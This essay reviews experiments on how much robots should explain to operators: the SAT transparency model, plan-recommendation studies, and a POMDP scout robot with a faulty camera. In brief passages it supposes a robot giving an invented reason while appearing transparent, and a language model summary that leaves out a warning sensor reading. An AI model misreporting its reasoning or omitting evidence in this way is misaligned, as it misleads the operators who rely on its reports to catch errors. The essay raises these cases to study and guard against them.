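A driver supervises one car, but a soldier may supervise several robots while watching for threats and answering messages from headquarters. Much of the research on what the robots should show the soldier uses a model that the US Army researcher Jessie Chen and her colleagues proposed in 2014.

### Three levels of information

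*Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018) describes the SAT model and the experiments based on it. SAT draws on Endsley's theory of situation awareness, in which a person perceives her surroundings, then comprehends what they mean, then projects what will happen next. The model sets out what an agent should tell her about itself to support each step. For example, a patrol robot that leaves its usual route around a base at night might display the following.

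| Level | What the display covers | Message |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Current state, goal and plan | "Leaving the north fence for the fuel store." |
| 2 | Reasons and constraints | "A motion sensor there has gone off, and I am the nearest robot." |
| 3 | Expected outcome and uncertainty | "I will arrive in 4 minutes. Nobody will watch the north fence for about 15. There is a 60% chance that the sensor reacted to an animal." |

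Experimenters usually add the levels one at a time, so a level 2 display also includes level 1. But Bhaskara (2017), in *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact*, notes that Chen's group thought operators might need only the first and third levels when time is short. An operator could decide whether to send another robot to the fence without knowing about the motion sensor.

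The model specifies what an explanation should cover but does not require it to match the robot's actual reasoning, so a robot could display an invented reason at level 2 and still satisfy the model.

### Choosing between two plans

Mercado and colleagues tested the three levels in *Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management* (2016). College students played the operator of several uncrewed vehicles. For each mission, a simulated agent recommended one plan and offered an alternative. Each student completed eight missions with each of three displays: the plans alone, the plans with reasons, and the plans with reasons and uncertainty. In three of every eight missions, outside information, such as the commander's intent or an intelligence report, made the recommendation wrong.

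Students accepted about 76% of the correct recommendations when they saw only the plans. According to Bhaskara, this rose to 87% when the display added reasons and 89% when it also added uncertainty, though the difference between these two figures was not significant. The 2018 review of the SAT experiments reports that students were also best at rejecting wrong recommendations with the fullest display. Neither workload nor response time increased.

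Bhaskara reports that trust ratings rose only when the display included uncertainty, although the reasons alone were enough to make students accept more of the good plans.

The agent's mistakes in this experiment were unusually easy for an operator to catch. For example, the agent might recommend a drone because it is the fastest, when the commander has just sent a message that staying out of sight matters more than speed. An operator who can see that the agent chose the drone for its speed immediately knows what is wrong. Without the reason, she has to work out whether the agent took the message into account.

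Stowers and colleagues repeated the experiment with a redesigned display. Performance was again best with the most information, and workload did not rise, but this time people took longer to respond. Bhaskara points out that their 2016 report omitted the statistics needed to judge the differences in acceptance.

### A scout with a faulty camera

An operator has a harder job when the robot's sensors are faulty, since she may have nothing to compare their readings with. Wang, Pynadath and Hill (2016), in *Trust Calibration within a Human-Robot Team*, studied this case with 140 online workers. Each worker searched a simulated town of eight buildings three times with a scout robot. The robot scanned each building with a chemical sensor, a camera and a microphone, then declared it safe or dangerous. The worker decided whether to wear protective gear, which took about 30 seconds to put on and 30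 to take off. A worker who entered a dangerous building without it died in the simulation, and the team had to start the town again.

The robot chose its advice with a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a method for acting when the true state of the world is hidden. It keeps a probability for each possible state, updates these from its sensors, and picks the action with the best expected result. Suppose the chance of gunmen in a café is 20% before the scan, and the robot's model of its camera assumes that it misses gunmen 30% of the time and never raises a false alarm. If the camera shows nobody, the chance of gunmen falls to

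$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.3}{0.2 \times 0.3 + 0.8} \approx 0.07.$$

If starting again would waste 600 seconds, going in without gear has an expected delay of 0.07 × 600 = 42 seconds. That is less than the 60 seconds the gear takes, so the robot declares the café safe and can add that it is 93% confident.

But if the camera is broken and never detects anyone, the lack of a detection is not evidence of safety. The risk is still 20%, going in unprotected would lose the worker an average of 120 seconds, and she should wear the gear. If the robot said "I am 93% confident," it would report its calculation accurately but still mislead her. A second sensor can reduce this danger, because the robot's confidence would drop if its microphone picked up a hostile conversation.

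In the experiment, some workers had a robot that was always right. Others had one whose camera missed gunmen, so that it sometimes called a dangerous building safe. About one in six of its recommendations was wrong. The robot gave its advice with no explanation, with a confidence figure, or with the readings from all three sensors. Wang and colleagues did not report correct acceptance and correct rejection separately, but their other figures imply approximate values. If $e$ is the share of advice that is wrong, $F$ the share of advice followed and $C$ the share of decisions that were correct, then

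$$\text{right advice accepted} = \frac{F + C - e}{2(1-e)}, \qquad \text{wrong advice rejected} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{C - F}{2e}.$$

The table gives the results for the robot with the faulty camera. The last two rows come from these formulas.

| | No explanation | Sensor readings | Confidence figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rated trust in its ability (1 to 7) | 4.31 | 6.07 | 6.15 |
| Advice followed | 74.2% | 81.5% | 84.6% |
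| Correct decisions | 71.9% | 87.0% | 91.9% |
| Successful missions | 52.2% | 93.7% | 97.1% |
| Right advice accepted (estimate) | 78% | 91% | 96% |
| Wrong advice rejected (estimate) | 43% | 66% | 72% |

The estimates are rough, because people who had to restart went back into buildings they already knew, which may have changed the share of wrong advice they faced. Still, people seem to have accepted a good deal more of the good advice and a good deal less of the bad, which is an improvement however serious a mistake would be. In the earlier example of a driver judging 100 decisions, explanations made her accept more good decisions but also more bad ones.

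Someone who followed every recommendation from this robot would have been right in about 83% of cases. People who received explanations did better than that, while people who received none did worse, presumably because they had noticed that the robot made mistakes but could not tell which recommendations to doubt.

The trust ratings are less reassuring, because the faulty robot scored 6.07 or 6.15 when it gave explanations, almost as high as the perfect robot's 6.18 to 6.57. Wang and colleagues suggest that people trusted the faulty robot more because its explanations made it more useful. That trust is reasonable while a person is there to read the explanations, but the ratings would badly mislead a commander who used them to decide whether the robot could scout a town alone.

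People shown a confidence figure also felt they understood the robot's decisions better than they had reason to. They rated their understanding at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 3.66 for people without explanations, although the confidence figure doesn't show how the robot reached its decision. They could not have told a technician to replace the camera, though people who saw the sensor readings might have been able to.

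Two features of the study make the benefit less certain. A companion paper by the same team, *The Impact of POMDP-Generated Explanations on Trust and Performance in Human-Robot Teams* (2016), reports that the people without explanations took part in a first round of recruitment and those with the explanations in the table took part in a second, so assignment to the groups was not fully random. The companion paper's analysis also excluded 18 people for incomplete entries, all of whom had been receiving explanations. If people who struggled with the messages were more likely to give up, the explanations would look more helpful than they were. Only a large bias could account for the whole rise in successful missions from 52% to over 90%, but the true gain may be smaller.

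### When explanations did not help

One explanation in the companion paper failed. It gave the chemical sensor and camera readings but not the microphone reading, and added advice about protective gear. With the faulty robot, people who got this explanation succeeded in 43% of missions, slightly fewer than people who got no explanation, and they trusted the robot no more. They could read that the camera had found no gunmen, but those who doubted the camera had no way to tell whether gunmen were there. The successful explanation added the microphone reading and dropped the gear advice, so the experiment doesn't fully separate the effects of these two changes. The microphone reading seems more likely to have caused the improvement.

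Explanations made no significant difference with the robot that was always right. People without explanations already followed 93.4% of its advice, while those who saw a confidence figure followed 87.8%. That gap may be chance, or seeing "78% confident" may have made some people hesitate over good advice. None of the robots was bad enough that people should have ignored it, so the experiment cannot show whether an explanation would help people recognise such a robot.

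Adding detail to a robot's explanation can undo its benefit. In *Agent Reasoning Transparency* (Wright, Chen and colleagues, 2017), people guided a convoy with an agent that suggested route changes. One group saw only the suggestion, and a second also saw a reason, such as dense fog ahead. A third group saw the reason and the age of the report it was based on, for example one hour. When people knew little about the alternative route, seeing the reason made them less likely to accept suggestions uncritically, and they chose better routes. Adding the age of the report removed this benefit.

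Nobody told the participants how to interpret the age of a report, and the 2018 review suggests they found it ambiguous. Age should be useful because fog can clear in an hour, so "This report is an hour old, so the fog may have cleared" might have worked better, although Wright and colleagues did not test it. The two groups that performed worse reported higher trust.

In a second experiment, Wright and colleagues gave people information about both routes. The effect of the agent's reasons then depended on the person. The reasons seemed to harm people who described themselves as prone to complacency more than they helped anyone else. An operator who can already compare the routes may gain little from the agent's comparison and may be tempted to rely on it instead of making her own.

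Showing operators a robot's uncertainty has had mixed results too. In an experiment by Selkowitz and colleagues, people watched for threats while monitoring a robotic mule that carried a squad's supplies. They understood the robot better and trusted it more when its display included predictions as well as reasons, but adding its uncertainty brought no further benefit. Mercado's students, by contrast, trusted their agent more only once they could see its uncertainty. This may be because the students had to accept or reject a plan, so a doubt about the plan could change their decision, while the people with the mule mostly had to monitor it.

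Reading explanations takes time, though studies disagree about how much this matters. *Agent Transparency for Intelligent Target Identification in the Maritime Domain* (Chan, 2017) describes an experiment by Helldin in which people classified targets with an automated aid. When the aid showed its reasoning, they performed better but took longer and reported more workload. They thought more training would help. Chan also describes a study by Rovira and colleagues in which information behind an agent's decision helped only when the task was demanding. Busy operators may gain the most from an explanation, provided they can take it in at a glance, because they have the least time to work out the agent's reasons themselves.

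There must be situations where even a short explanation takes too long. Nayyar et al. (2020) make this argument about robots that guide people out of buildings in an emergency. Emergency staff train to avoid conversation because it slows an evacuation, and a robot that stops to explain itself could slow it too. A soldier under fire is in a similar position, so the robot can explain itself afterward, as a car can after braking suddenly.

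The most worrying failure would be an operator accepting bad advice because the reason sounds good. Wang and colleagues cite earlier work by Dzindolet's group, in which telling people beforehand why an automated aid might make mistakes raised their trust in it, even though it was unreliable. The explanation gave people a reason to excuse the aid's errors but did not help identify them.

A language model could make such excuses more persuasive. Wang's robot filled in templates, so when its camera found nobody and its microphone picked up hostile voices, it had to report both. A language model asked for a one-line summary might write, "The café appears secure, with no armed persons visible." That could describe the camera image accurately but would omit the microphone reading that should have made the operator put on the gear. The results with templates therefore may not hold for generated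 text. A builder who wants to use a language model should repeat Wang's experiment with it and count how often operators reject the wrong advice.

### How far the results carry to the field

Only one of Wang's 140 participants was on active service, and three had training in reconnaissance or search and rescue. Mercado and Stowers both used students. A trained soldier may need the robot's reasons less because she can better judge which buildings look suspicious, or she may make better use of them because she knows what a faulty camera would miss.

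Some evidence comes from professionals outside the military. In *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Task Performance*, van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues had 34 ship's navigators interpret information from a system that avoids collisions and groundings. Van de Merwe's dissertation, *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, which includes a systematic review, reports that transparency affected situation awareness and task performance in collision avoidance tests, but not mental workload. It concludes that insight into a system's reasoning is an important prerequisite for safe supervision. These findings make it less likely that the benefits seen in students are limited to novices, but the tests involved no decisions about whether to attack and no jamming of instruments.

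The experiments were also short. Wang's participants had about 90 minutes for all three missions and the questionnaires, which is enough time to notice that a robot makes mistakes. But a soldier might work with the same robot for months. She could learn its habits and need fewer explanations, or she could stop reading them, and a 90-minute session would not show either change.

Mistakes had mild consequences for Wang's participants, who lost time when their character died but still received the same $10. The faulty robot was wrong in about one of every six recommendations, which probably kept people more alert than they would be with a robot that had been right for months.

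The evidence supports building robots that give operators a short reason they can check against something they know, and a warning when the robot's sensors disagree. It does not support adding details merely because the robot has them. Bhaskara reviewed five studies and similarly found that some information about an agent's reasoning usually improved performance, that more sometimes made it worse, and that nobody had established the right amount.

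All of these experiments tested explanations that people received while they could still act on them, not the debriefing after a long mission that Langley and colleagues had in mind. Johnson's trial of Debrief with Naval Reserve pilots came closer, but he reported the pilots' opinions, not whether they judged the simulated pilot correctly.

To test debriefing properly, a researcher would give commanders a robot's account of a six-hour mission and let them question the robot. Some robots would have made sensible choices in difficult conditions, and others would have a fault, such as a camera that mistakes shadows for barriers. Each commander would then decide whether to send the robot out again, change its orders or keep it in the workshop. The researcher would count how often commanders kept back faulty robots and sent out sound ones, and compare the results with those of commanders who had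 only a map of the route and the photographs. In some missions, the fault should occur hours before the event the commander is likely to ask about, because otherwise a robot that can explain only its last decision would pass.
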